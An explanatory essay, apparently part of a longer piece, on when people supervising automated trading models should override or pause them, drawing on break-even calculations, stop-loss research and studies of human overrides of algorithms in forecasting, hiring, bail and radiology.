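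Citigroup had shown signs of the same habit before 2022. In November 2020, a trader closed a pop-up about price limits and later said such pop-ups were frequent. A software update had wrongly applied clients' price limits to the firm's own trades, and the loss was minor. A few months earlier, internal auditors had found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. In the 2018 incident, the monitoring system had also listed alerts without ranking them by size. In 2022, a single line comparing the basket's value with the desk's usual trades would probably have helped more than 711 separate warnings.

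Some skills fade faster than others. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, planning the next step and recognising instrument failures. If the same is true of trading, a supervisor will probably remember how to use the kill function but may struggle to work out which positions the firm actually holds and which hedges no longer work.

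### What training and drills change

Warning people that automation can fail seems to reduce over-trust less than letting them experience a failure. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with the help of a program that diagnosed faults. Those whose training included wrong diagnoses checked the program's later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could be wrong, but they still didn't check everything they should have.

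Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with supervisors of trading models, or shown that drills reduce their losses, but the aviation and plant studies suggest what a useful drill would include. In a test copy of the system, a colleague could freeze a price or duplicate an order without warning and time how long the supervisor takes to cancel every order. In some drills the usual stop button should fail, as the Citigroup trader's first attempts did. In others, the orders should stop halfway through a hedge, so the supervisor has to reconstruct the positions and decide what to close.

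Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training has to teach general strategies as well as specific responses. One such strategy is to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards. It would have worked at Knight, even though no drill was likely to include Power Peg.

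## Why is overriding the model too often a risk?

A supervisor who suspects a malfunction is right to disconnect the model before investigating. Doing the same after a bad quarter tends to lose money, because models that work properly also have bad quarters, and they earn nothing while they are off.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the supervisor is thinking of stopping the model. Let *p* be the probability that the model is at fault, *B* the loss the stop avoids if it is, *C* the profit the stop forgoes if the model is healthy, and *t* the cost of trading out and back in. The supervisor pays *t* either way, so the stop raises expected profit when

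pB − (1 − p)C − t > 0

which is the same as

p > (C + t) ÷ (B + C)

For the $100 million model, with everything as a percentage of capital:

| | One-day stop for a suspected malfunction | Three-month stop for suspected degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided, *B* | 5% | 1% |
| Profit forgone, *C* | 0.04% | 2.5% |
| Trading cost, *t* | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| The stop pays if *p* exceeds | about 5% | about 77% |

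*C* follows from the model's expected profit of $10 million a year, but both values of *B* are assumptions. A malfunction that costs $5 million is small compared with Knight Capital's. The 1% assumed for degradation is fairly pessimistic. A model with worthless forecasts would lose about $0.6 million a quarter to trading costs, so it would lose $1 million only if its forecasts were slightly worse than worthless or its costs had risen.

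With a threshold of 5%, a supervisor can be wrong about malfunctions 19 times out of 20 and still save slightly more than they lose. The 19 needless stops cost about $4.6 million in total, and the one justified stop saves $4.8 million.

The threshold also depends on how the supervisor stops the model. Pausing it without selling anything incurs almost no trading costs, so the one-day threshold falls below 1%. Selling the whole portfolio in one day and buying it back in another would cost about 1.3% of capital, by the earlier rule of thumb for price impact, and would raise the threshold to about 26%. When the evidence is weak, pausing is therefore better than selling, as long as the danger comes from orders the model hasn't sent yet.

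Doctors have used the same calculation for decades. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent about treating a patient. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this probability as 1 ÷ (1 + benefit ÷ harm), which is the trading rule without the trading cost. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very probable, but want to be almost certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy. Similarly, the three-month stop requires more certainty than the one-day stop.

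### How often a worried supervisor is right

People find it hard to estimate *p*, partly because they forget how rare real faults are. Suppose 2% of the episodes that worry a supervisor are real. The supervisor is a good judge who catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags only 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 episodes:

| | Episodes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 20 | 18 |
| Nothing wrong | 980 | 98 |
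| Total | 1,000 | 116 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged episodes are real, so the supervisor is right about 16% of the time. That accuracy is high enough to justify the one-day stop but far too low to justify the three-month one.

These rates are illustrative, but the problem is hard to avoid while real faults are this rare. To be right 77% of the time, the supervisor could wrongly flag only about one harmless episode in 180. It is easier to review only episodes that are more likely to be real faults. The chart in the earlier example gave one false alarm every ten years, so about half its alarms would be real if the model also degraded once every ten years. If the same supervisor reviewed only those alarms, using evidence other than profit, 90% of the alarms they flagged would be real faults.

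### Overrides follow losses

Supervisors often want to switch off a model after a loss, but rarely after a gain. Rej and colleagues point out that both managers and investors tend to underestimate how long and deep an ordinary drawdown can be. If returns are independent, a loss doesn't change a healthy model's expected future returns. The $100 million model's expected profit for next month is $0.83 million, whether it made or lost $5 million this month.

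A stop-loss rule sells when losses reach a set level and buys back later under a set condition. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, calculated that if returns are independent, such a rule lowers the expected return by the share of time spent out of the market multiplied by the strategy's average return above the risk-free rate.

Suppose a supervisor pauses the $100 million model whenever its drawdown exceeds a limit. To know when to restart, the supervisor keeps a shadow book, a running record of what the model would have earned without human overrides, and switches the model back on when the drawdown in that record falls below the limit again. Using the drawdown formula from earlier, and ignoring trading costs:

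| Pause when the drawdown exceeds | Share of time paused | Expected profit lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 37% | $3.7 million |
| $10 million | 14% | $1.4 million |
| $15 million | 5% | $0.5 million |

Pausing also reduces risk, but not by enough to compensate. With the $5 million limit, the Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to about 0.8.

A healthy model can also easily reach a fixed loss limit. *Stop loss and investment returns* considers a strategy with an average return of 10% and a stop at a 5% loss. The chance of hitting the stop is 1.68% if volatility is 5%, but 69.29% if volatility is 20%. For the $100 million model, which has a volatility of 10%, the same formula gives a 32% chance in the first year, so a firm with this rule would stop about one in three healthy new models like it.

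The table assumes that the supervisor restarts the model promptly, but people often don't. Kaminski and Lo describe a "snake-bite" effect, a reluctance to return to a strategy after losing money on it, and they set a condition for re-entry in advance partly for this reason. An automatic limit can also keep a model from trading again. Hsieh (2023), in *On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading*, studied a program that shrinks its positions as its drawdown nears a limit. Close to the limit, the program in effect stops trading and may miss the profits that follow. In tests on share funds and cryptocurrency, adding an automatic restart could improve the results even after trading costs.

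Large investors who replace their fund managers have a similar problem. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* covers 3,400 pension funds and similar investors from 1994 to 2003. These investors hired managers after large gains, and their returns would have been no different if they had kept the managers they fired. In *Choosing Investment Managers*, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2020) looked at decisions covering $1.6 trillion between 2002 and 2017 and found that the chosen firms later earned significantly less than those the investors passed over. This is only indirect evidence about trading models, because a fund manager can change in ways that a program doesn't.

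### Missing the few trades that pay

A trend-following model resembles the momentum model but holds each position until the trend turns, so it closes losing trades quickly and keeps winning ones for a long time. Potters and Bouchaud (2008), in *Trend followers lose more often than they gain*, solved a simple version mathematically and found that it loses on 63.5% of its trades, but its average gain is about 1.7 times its average loss. In their simulation on the Swiss franc against the dollar from 1985 to 2005, the strategy lost on 60.5% of trades. The average profit in the mathematical version is zero by construction, so the result describes the pattern of gains and losses and doesn't show that trend following works.

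Suppose a profitable model of this kind makes ten trades a year. Six lose $1 million each and four gain $4 million each, so it makes $10 million. A supervisor who cancels trades at random will be right about six times out of ten, but will still cost the firm an average of $1 million per cancelled trade. Closing winning trades early can cost even more per trade. If the supervisor closes every winner at $2 million, the yearly profit falls from $10 million to $2 million.

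Taking this model out of the market at a random time costs no more on average than doing the same to any other model with the same expected profit. But the cost comes in rare, large amounts. Most interruptions therefore seem to cost nothing or even look like good decisions, and a supervisor can easily conclude, wrongly, that overriding the model is harmless or helpful.

A supervisor who pauses a trend-following model for three months may miss the one trend that makes the year profitable, whereas pausing it for an afternoon will probably miss little. *Risk Premia* (2014) measured the skewness of trend-following returns as 0.43 for daily returns and 1.72 for monthly ones, so large gains stand out more over a month than over a day. *Tail protection for long investors* (2016) explains that the model's profit depends roughly on the square of the price move over the period in which it measures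 trends, so a big move in either direction produces a large profit, while small moves produce small losses.

The risk of overriding too often is greatest after a long period of flat returns. *Trends and Risk Premia* (Dao, Hoehener and colleagues, 2017) reports that trend following made almost nothing from 2009 to 2014 and that many investors declared it dead. From 2015 to August 2017 it performed in line with its long-term average. Earlier work by the same group put the long-run Sharpe ratio of a diversified version at about 0.7. A healthy strategy with that ratio has roughly a 6% chance of making nothing over any given five years, which is unlucky but not extraordinary. Dao and colleagues work at Capital Fund Management, so they have an interest in the answer, and three years of recovery prove little. Still, five flat years were much weaker evidence for leaving in 2014 than they seemed.

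### Removing one side of a hedge

Cancelling one of the model's positions can increase the firm's risk. Suppose the model buys $2 million of one carmaker's shares and shorts $2 million of another's, because it expects the first to do better. Each share typically moves 2% a day, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Gains on one position therefore tend to offset losses on the other, and the pair's daily profit has a standard deviation of about $25,000. If the supervisor cancels either position, the standard deviation rises to about $40,000.

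The supervisor cancels the short position in the second carmaker because its shares have been rising and the position looks like a mistake. The firm now has half as much money in the market, but the standard deviation of its daily profit or loss is nearly 60% higher, at $40,000. If all carmakers' shares fall by 5%, the firm loses $100,000 on a trade that was designed not to depend on how the industry performs.

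The supervisor may have been right about the second carmaker, but replaced the model's forecast of the difference between two shares with a bet on one of them. Before removing a position like this, a supervisor should find out what it offsets, and then either remove both positions or replace the one removed.

### The cost of leaving and returning

A supervisor who exits and re-enters five times a year, at $200,000 each time, spends $1 million, a tenth of the model's expected profit. The firm pays this even if the overrides are no better or worse than chance.

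Overriding the model to exit a position costs more when other firms are exiting too. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), a simulation study of automated wealth management, notes that drawdown limits cause large, sudden sales. In simulated markets where every investor used such a limit, spreading the sales over five days reduced a measure of extreme losses by 34% (margin of error: 17 percentage points). A supervisor who decides to exit because of suspected degradation can usually take a week to do so, but may not have that long if the model is malfunctioning.

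### A record that no longer describes the model

After enough overrides, the firm's profits no longer show how good the model is. In *Efficient Automated Trading System Overrides*, published by QuantInsti, a company that teaches algorithmic trading, a trader describes a week of interfering with automated systems. The interference mostly reduced the trader's profits, and the trader complained that it also ruined the performance data, because the results reflected both the trader's decisions and the program's. One trader's week is very weak evidence about profits, but the problem with the data arises whether overrides make or lose money.

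Suppose overrides cost the $100 million model $4 million a year, leaving a profit of $6 million. The CUSUM chart described earlier, set to give a false alarm every ten years, would now signal about every five, even though the model itself has not got worse. If the supervisor responds with more overrides, results get worse and the alarms become more frequent. Overrides can also hide a real decline in the model. A few lucky guesses by the supervisor could keep profits up for a year after the model's forecasts had become worthless.

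Pausing the model also slows the collection of evidence about whether it works. If the model is off a quarter of the time, it takes more than eight years to collect the six years of trading needed to tell a Sharpe ratio of 1 from 0. A shadow book, which records the trades the model would have made while paused, solves most of this problem, although it relies on estimates of what those trades would have cost.

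### How often should a person intervene?

A supervisor who never touches the model has a different problem, because the model's assumptions about the market gradually go out of date. *Predictable Forward Performance Processes* (Liang, Strub and Wang, 2023) models the trade-off between outdated assumptions and the cost of updating them. A human expert runs an automated trading system that invests in one share and uses the probability that the share will rise, which changes over time. The expert can find out the current probability and pass it to the system, but each update costs a fixed percentage of the expert's wealth. Between updates, the system keeps trading on the last value it received.

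Liang and colleagues look for the schedule with the best guaranteed result, assuming the probability drifts in the most harmful way within set bounds. In simplified notation, the expert should update every *m* periods, choosing the *m* that maximises

(a × g₁ × g₂ × … × gₘ)^(1/m)

Here *a* is the effect of paying for one update, and each *g* is the effect of trading for one period on information of a given age. The information is fresh in the first period, so g₁ is 1, and the later values get smaller. A longer gap between updates spreads the cost over more periods but lets the information get older.

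In the main example, the share price rises or falls by 20% each period, and the probability of a rise starts at 60%. That probability can drift by about 1% of its value per period, and each update costs 0.2% of wealth. The scores below are the guaranteed expected utility (the value the expert places on wealth) as a proportion of its starting level.

| Periods between updates | Score after 12 periods | Score after 48 periods |
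|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.991 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 48 | – | 0.003 |

Updating every three periods is best over both horizons and over 24 periods. Updating every period is as bad as updating every six. Never updating is a far worse mistake than updating constantly, because the expert can lose almost everything instead of a little. That is the worst case, but it is still a reason not to leave a model alone indefinitely.

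Updates should be less frequent when costs are higher, and usually more frequent when uncertainty is greater. But if uncertainty grows only in the periods just after an update, updating less often can be better, because a new update soon becomes unreliable too. In a second example, an expert with more past data should also update less often, because one new observation changes the estimate less.

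None of these reasons depends on whether the system has just lost money. A supervisor should schedule reviews of the model's inputs according to how quickly they go out of date and how much a review costs, then keep to that schedule through good and bad months. The three-period figure doesn't carry over to real trading, where no period resembles a 20% jump up or down.

The result also overstates the benefit of human intervention, because the expert in this model always learns the true probability, whereas a real supervisor pays for an opinion that may be wrong. The expert also updates the system's inputs but doesn't overrule its trades. In *Optimal Investment with Costly Expert Opinions* (2024), the investor chooses when to buy each opinion, which is closer to a supervisor's position, but the opinions still inform the trading strategy rather than overrule it.

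### When waiting costs more than acting

The case against frequent overrides depends on *B* being small compared with *C*, which isn't true of some strategies, such as the short-volatility strategy of selling options. Dao and colleagues give a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 for one version. At the same volatility as the $100 million model, it would earn about $0.3 million a week. If a crisis could cost it $20 million in a week, stopping it for a week is worthwhile when the probability of a crisis exceeds about 2.4%, assuming the usual trading cost of $200,000. But the supervisor has to act early. Once the crisis has started, closing the positions might cost $2 million, which raises the threshold to 11%, and much of the loss may already have happened.

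Momentum strategies in individual shares resemble trend following but can suffer sudden large losses. Alpha Architect's *Taming the Momentum Roller Coaster* (2016) summarises a backtest that closed any position after a 10% loss and held cash until the end of the month. With equal amounts in each share, the worst monthly loss fell from 49.79% to 11.36%, and the average return rose. The shares the strategy bought earned about the same with the rule as without it (1.27% a month against 1.24%), so most of the gain probably came from closing bets against shares that had started to rise. This is strong evidence for a stop-loss, as far as a backtest can be. But the rule acted automatically on every position and always restarted the next month, whereas a supervisor who steps in when a loss feels too large has no fixed rule for when to stop or restart.

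Stopping after losses can also raise returns when losses tend to continue. Kaminski and Lo show that, before trading costs and with reasonable settings, a stop-loss raises the expected return if the correlation between one period's return and the next is at least as large as the Sharpe ratio for the same period. For the $100 million model, the monthly correlation would have to be at least 0.29, which is high. Kaminski and Lo also tested stop-losses on S&P 500 futures from 1993 to 2011, moving the money into US Treasury note futures after a loss. Rules based on short periods reduced returns over a wide range of settings, but some rules based on longer periods helped, and one raised the return by 1.5% and the Sharpe ratio by as much as 20%. The investment managers quoted in AdvisorAnalyst's *Stop the Losses* (2025) apply stop-losses to whole quantitative strategies.

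Kaminski and Lo also consider a strategy that switches between a good and a bad state. Their condition for a stop to raise the expected return is the break-even rule with no trading cost. If the strategy still earns more than the risk-free rate in its bad state, moving to cash lowers the expected return even when the supervisor identifies that state perfectly. For example, if the $100 million model's Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0.3, the model has clearly degraded, but it still earns $3 million a year more than cash.

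The best reason to stop such a model is that the firm has a better use for the money. In the three-month example, the 77% threshold applies if the capital is held in cash. If the firm can move the capital to another model that earns half as much as the healthy one, the threshold falls to about 41%, or to about 6% if the other model is as good as the healthy one. A firm with several sound models can therefore act on suspected degradation much sooner than a firm with only one, provided it hasn't overestimated the replacement in the same way as the original.

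Halving the positions doesn't change the break-even probability much, because it also halves *B* and *C* and roughly halves *t*. But it halves the cost of being wrong and keeps the model trading, so the firm continues to learn about it.

The rule also weights every dollar equally, which is wrong if a loss could close the firm. A fund whose lenders will withdraw credit after a 20% loss has to include in *B* everything it would lose by closing, so *B* may be several times the trading loss. The fund may have to cut positions that it expects to recover, as happened in August 2007.

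## What happened when people overruled models?

Studies that compare people's overrides with the model outputs they replaced have found that the overrides did harm more often than good. The clear exceptions mostly involve people who had information the model lacked. But nearly all of this evidence comes from retailers, manufacturers, hiring managers and courts. No published study seems to follow professional supervisors as they override live trading models, and a firm that keeps such records has little reason to share them.

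### Investors who could depart from the program

One of the closest comparisons in finance comes from a service run by Joel Greenblatt, an American fund manager, that chose shares by a fixed formula. Clients could let the firm follow the formula for them, or pick shares from the formula's list themselves and decide when to trade. In a 2012 article for Morningstar, Greenblatt reported that the managed accounts had gained 84.1% over two years after expenses, while the self-managed accounts had gained 59.4%. The S&P 500 gained 62.7%, so the clients who used their own judgement did slightly worse than the market, even though they were choosing from the formula's list.

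Greenblatt says many of these clients avoided companies with bad news, including some of the biggest winners, and sold after poor results. But he was selling the service that came out ahead. Clients also chose their own type of account, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Anyone who held cash in a rising market would have lagged, however well they picked shares.

In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues found a better result for human involvement. They had 137 people trade an imaginary share in 17 laboratory sessions. The share paid an average dividend of 50 cents in each of 15 periods, so it was worth $7.50 at the start and 50 cents less after each period. In 13 sessions, participants could also launch simple robots that bought or sold at prices the participants set. Some could stop their robots at any time, while others had to let them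 run until the period ended.

Participants who used robots earned no more on average than those who didn't, but those who used robots and traded by hand at the same time earned more. Each robot kept to its fixed price even if a bubble pushed the share far above its value, while a person trading alongside it could react to the bubble. Professional models are less rigid. Participants also decided for themselves whether to combine the two methods, so the better traders may have been more likely to do it. Total earnings in a session were fixed, apart from luck with dividends, so any extra profit came from the other participants.

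*Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023) came closer to testing overrides directly. Participants traded three imaginary shares three times a day, from their own phones and computers. They traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, then chose whether to keep the algorithm for a third. Some had an algorithm that bought and sold according to each share's chance of rising, while others had one that only blocked trades. In each group, only some participants could override the algorithm.

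Participants with an algorithm were less prone to the disposition effect, the habit of selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen. This was true even when they could override the algorithm. Yet most participants declined the algorithm in the third week. They were more willing to accept one they could override, and less willing if they had done well on their own. In an exit survey, some who refused it wrongly believed it had done worse than they had, and others didn't want to give up control.

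That mistake is understandable, because even the better algorithm made the right trading decision only 55% of the time. Telling 55% from 50% with the same error rates as in the earlier tests would take about 600 independent decisions. Each participant had about 60 price changes to go by in a week in this market.

In each of 12 sessions of an experiment at the University of Mannheim, the participant who scored highest on financial knowledge and numeracy became the fund manager. The others chose ten times whether the manager or an algorithm would invest for them. Each choice covered six decisions between a bond that paid €3 and a share that paid either €5 or €1. The share's probability of paying €5 was either 70% or 30%, and nobody knew which. The algorithm followed the best available strategy, but even someone who knew the probability would have picked the lower payment 30% of the time.

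When the fees were equal, 56% of investors chose the algorithm at first. This share fell to 44% around the middle of the experiment, then rose to 63%. Investors left the human manager after poor results just as readily as they left the algorithm. They focused on returns, especially the latest ones, and gave little weight to whether a decision had been sensible when it was made. If supervisors do the same, they will override a model after a bad run even if they are not biased against models.

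### What traders say about leaving algorithms alone

Professional traders say they have to work at restraint. *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity* (2017), by the sociologists Christian Borch and Ann-Christina Lange, draws on interviews with high-frequency traders, observation of their work, and how-to books. The traders try to keep their emotions from interfering with their algorithms and use self-discipline to limit their attachment to the algorithms. Attachment could plausibly lead a trader to switch off a sound algorithm out of fear or keep a failing one running out of pride.

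Some well-known practitioners make non-interference a rule. Alpha Architect (2014) quotes Jim Simons, founder of the hedge fund firm Renaissance, on the decision to rely entirely on models by 1998. He said staff follow the model "no matter how smart or dumb you think it is". Simons made at least one exception, according to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. During the losses of August 2007, he had the firm cut its positions against the advice of some colleagues because he wanted to make sure the fund survived.

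An anonymous high-frequency trader described a more routine exception. In response to takeover rumours, the trader widened the gap between buying and selling prices, looked for more information and, as a last resort, stopped quoting. This is close to the broken-leg case, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the model lacks.

Interviews like these show which habits traders admire, but not whether those habits make money. Interviewers are also more likely to choose successful traders, so they may miss those who faithfully followed a bad model until it put them out of business.

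The New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor for several months in 2020, during the pandemic, and relied entirely on electronic trading. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch compared this period with normal times. According to the Miami Herald, they found that people tended to do better than the all-electronic system on measures such as price efficiency, which is how well prices reflect available information. These measures concern the quality of the market for everyone who uses it. The floor traders weren't overruling a model because it had lost money, so the finding is little help in deciding whether a supervisor should.

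### Hedge funds run by rules and by people

If human judgement reliably improved on models, one might expect funds that rely on it to earn more. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared systematic and discretionary hedge funds, using a database of more than 9,000 funds from 1996 to 2014. A program classed a fund as systematic if its description contained part of a word such as "algorithm", "model" or "statistical". The researchers then removed the returns that came from well-known sources of risk, such as the overall stock market and the momentum factor.

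| Type of fund | Remaining return per year | Volatility | Return ÷ volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Discretionary macro | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Discretionary equity | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Macro funds bet on interest rates, currencies and other broad markets. The systematic funds are slightly ahead in the last column, but even after 18 and a half years each ratio has a standard error of about 0.23. Harvey and his three colleagues describe the two approaches as similar after adjusting for risk, and conclude that investors have no good reason to avoid systematic funds. All four had worked for or advised Man Group, which runs large systematic funds.

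The comparison doesn't show what happens when someone overrides a model. Systematic funds were defined as those with little or no daily human intervention, but nobody recorded how often their managers stepped in or what happened when they did. A fund whose manager often interfered with a good model would count as systematic, and so would a discretionary fund that happened to mention a "model" in its description.

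More recent figures are also inconclusive. CAIA reports that systematic and discretionary funds performed similarly between 2009 and 2020, but that systematic funds had lagged since 2018 and did especially badly in the Covid-19 crisis. Discretionary managers may have adapted faster to an event that no model had in its data, but many other explanations would also fit, and one crisis is a small sample.

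### Sales forecasts, car parts, hiring and bail

Outside finance, researchers can often see both what the model recommended and how people changed it. In 2009, Robert Fildes and three colleagues published a study of more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies. Software predicted how much of each product would sell, and planners could adjust the prediction. Later sales showed whether the original or the adjusted forecast was closer.

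In three of the companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. If the software predicts sales of 1,000 units, a planner who cuts this to 600 probably has a specific reason, such as a cancelled order, while one who raises it to 1,030 may just be reacting to a good month. Such a small change also couldn't improve the forecast by much.

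Planners who raised a forecast were much less likely to improve it than those who lowered one, and more often moved it the wrong way. Fildes and colleagues suspected a general bias towards optimism. That bias may not carry over to trading, because a supervisor who has to explain every loss could easily lean towards pessimism. But a firm should probably still look separately at overrides in each direction.

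Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested overrides in a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, published in 2020. A data-driven tool recommended which products to stock, and the company's merchants could change its choices. Giving merchants this power reduced profitability by 5.77%. Overrides lowered profit on products that had been around for longer, but raised it on products whose sales were still growing, for which the tool had less history to learn from.

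Managers who often overruled a hiring test also got worse results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. After a firm introduced the test, new hires stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available ended up with workers who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from.

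Where Hoffman and colleagues had data on output, they saw no sign that managers were accepting shorter service in return for harder work, which could have been reasonable. Some managers surely knew things about applicants that the test had missed, but they seem to have made enough mistakes to outweigh that knowledge.

Averages can hide large differences between people. In a 2023 paper on American bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to striking events.

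Another bail study, a 2025 paper by Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, had the opposite result. It analysed a randomised trial in which a judge saw a risk assessment tool's recommendations in some cases but not others. The recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the tool would have made them worse. The two studies involved different courts and different tools. It therefore makes sense to find out how good a model is before deciding how much freedom to give the person overseeing it. For a trading model, that starts with the corrected backtest.

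### Why people abandon a model that has erred

People may overrule good models partly because they forgive human mistakes more readily. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, which were sometimes their own. One task was to predict how well MBA students would do, and another concerned air travel in the United States. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and how far off they were bet on it less often, even if they had also seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

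The participants' beliefs help to explain this. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's summary of the research, people thought algorithms were better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes, improving with practice and noticing exceptions to a rule. Someone who believes this will expect a model to repeat its mistakes but expect to learn from their own.

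In 2018, the same three researchers published a possible remedy. Participants forecast students' test scores and chose between using their own forecasts and a model's. They were much more willing to use the model when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The size of the changes they were allowed to make mattered little, so people seemed to want some control but not necessarily a lot.

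*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* replicated this result and found that participants' aversion to the algorithm fell significantly even when they could change its output by only a few percent. Gaudeul and Giannetti also found that people were more willing to adopt a trading algorithm if they could override it.

A firm could therefore let the supervisor of the $100 million model set its size anywhere between 90% and 110% of normal without giving a reason. A supervisor who kept it at 90% all year would cost the firm about $1 million of expected profit, while switching a healthy model off for six months would cost $5 million. Small, unexplained adjustments made sales forecasts worse, so the firm would be accepting a small, steady loss in return for a lower risk of a large one. It is not known whether a professional supervisor would be satisfied with so little control.

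Other researchers have found no aversion to algorithms, or even a preference for them. In a 2019 paper, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants hadn't yet seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may account for much of the difference from studies that found aversion. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. This casts doubt on the idea that experience makes a supervisor more willing to leave a model alone.

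The results in finance are divided too. Of nine earlier studies of financial decisions, five found that people were averse to algorithms, three had mixed results and one found that people preferred the algorithm. The Mannheim experiment also found no aversion. Some of these studies had people choose between an algorithm and an expert, and others between an algorithm and their own judgment. Overconfidence should matter more in the second situation, which is usually the one a supervisor faces when overriding a model.

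The risk of a loss may make the problem worse. *Casting out the devil with beelzebub* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment on whether this risk would push people towards a more accurate algorithm. Participants instead became less willing to use the algorithm, even though it was demonstrably better than a human expert. A trading model can lose money on any day, so its supervisor always faces this risk.

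### When people and AI decide together

Many firms hope that a person and a model will do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this in a 2024 meta-analysis that combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together.

On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better. The second difference was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. It depended heavily on which of them was stronger to begin with:

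| Stronger alone | Combination compared with the stronger one |
|---|---|
| People | 0.46 standard deviations better |
| The AI system | 0.54 standard deviations worse |

A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is right. People who are worse at it than the AI tend to reject good advice and accept bad advice. Combinations of people and AI also did worse on decisions than on creative tasks such as writing, and supervising a trading model mostly involves making decisions.

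The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems in them are old. In many of them, a person looked at every case and made the final choice. A model supervisor sees only a few of the model's thousands of trades, and could in principle override it only in the rare cases where people judge better than the model. The meta-analysis doesn't test whether people can recognise those cases.

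Experiments with radiologists suggest that people find it difficult to combine a model's prediction with their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues reported in 2023 that showing radiologists an AI system's predictions didn't consistently improve their diagnoses, although giving them more background on the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these errors, it was usually better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have them work on it together.

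A supervisor can make the same mistake by treating their own reaction to news as independent of the model's. Suppose a model that reads news has already cut its position in a retailer after a profit warning. The supervisor reads the warning, feels uneasy and cuts the position again. The unease seems to confirm the model's decision, but both came from the same announcement.

In 2025, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested ways of dividing fact-checking between people and AI. People gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy rather than because they distrusted the AI. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. That would be harder in trading, where a model is rarely confident about any single position and makes its money from small advantages on many.

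Evidence from share analysis is more encouraging. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an AI analyst that predicted share returns better than most human analysts. Adding the human forecasts made the predictions significantly better and reduced extreme errors. People did relatively well with companies in financial distress and those whose value lay in intangible assets, such as patents and brands. A statistical program combined the two sets of forecasts and set the weight given to each, and no analyst could overrule it. Human knowledge may therefore add more as one of the model's inputs than as a last-minute veto, at least where the same kind of judgement comes up often enough for a program to estimate its value.

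### What carries over to trading

People supervising trading models probably also tend to react to recent results, because this tendency appeared in several experiments that used financial decisions and random returns. The size of the effect is probably different, though. Overrides of a stocking tool cost 5.77% of its profit, but that is no reason to expect the same loss from overrides of a trading model.

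Feedback is much noisier in trading than in planning, where a planner can compare the forecast with the number of units sold. The $100 million model holds 50 positions of $2 million for about ten days each, so it opens about 1,260 a year and makes an average of about $8,000 on each. Suppose a supervisor with good judgment cancels positions just before the model opens them, and those positions would have lost $8,000 on average. The supervisor then beats random cancellation by about $16,000 per position. But the result of one position typically varies by about $126,000 over ten days, so it would take about 390 cancellations to detect that difference with the same error rates as before. A supervisor who cancels one position a week would need seven and a half years.

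Even if one supervisor in ten is as good as the best bail judges, trading firms and the supervisors themselves would struggle to tell which one. After 20 overrides, a supervisor with no skill has a 41% chance of having been right more often than wrong, and could easily mistake that record for skill.

News that a bank is in trouble has usually moved the share price before a supervisor can act, because other traders react to it too. By contrast, a manager who notices that an applicant is unusually patient may be the only person who knows it.

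This matters less if the supervisor is correcting a model's error about a public fact. For example, when a company splits each share into ten, the price drops from $500 to $50, and a model using unadjusted prices will record a 90% loss. The supervisor can block the resulting trade without knowing more than the market does, because investors already know about the split and it is only missing from the model's data.

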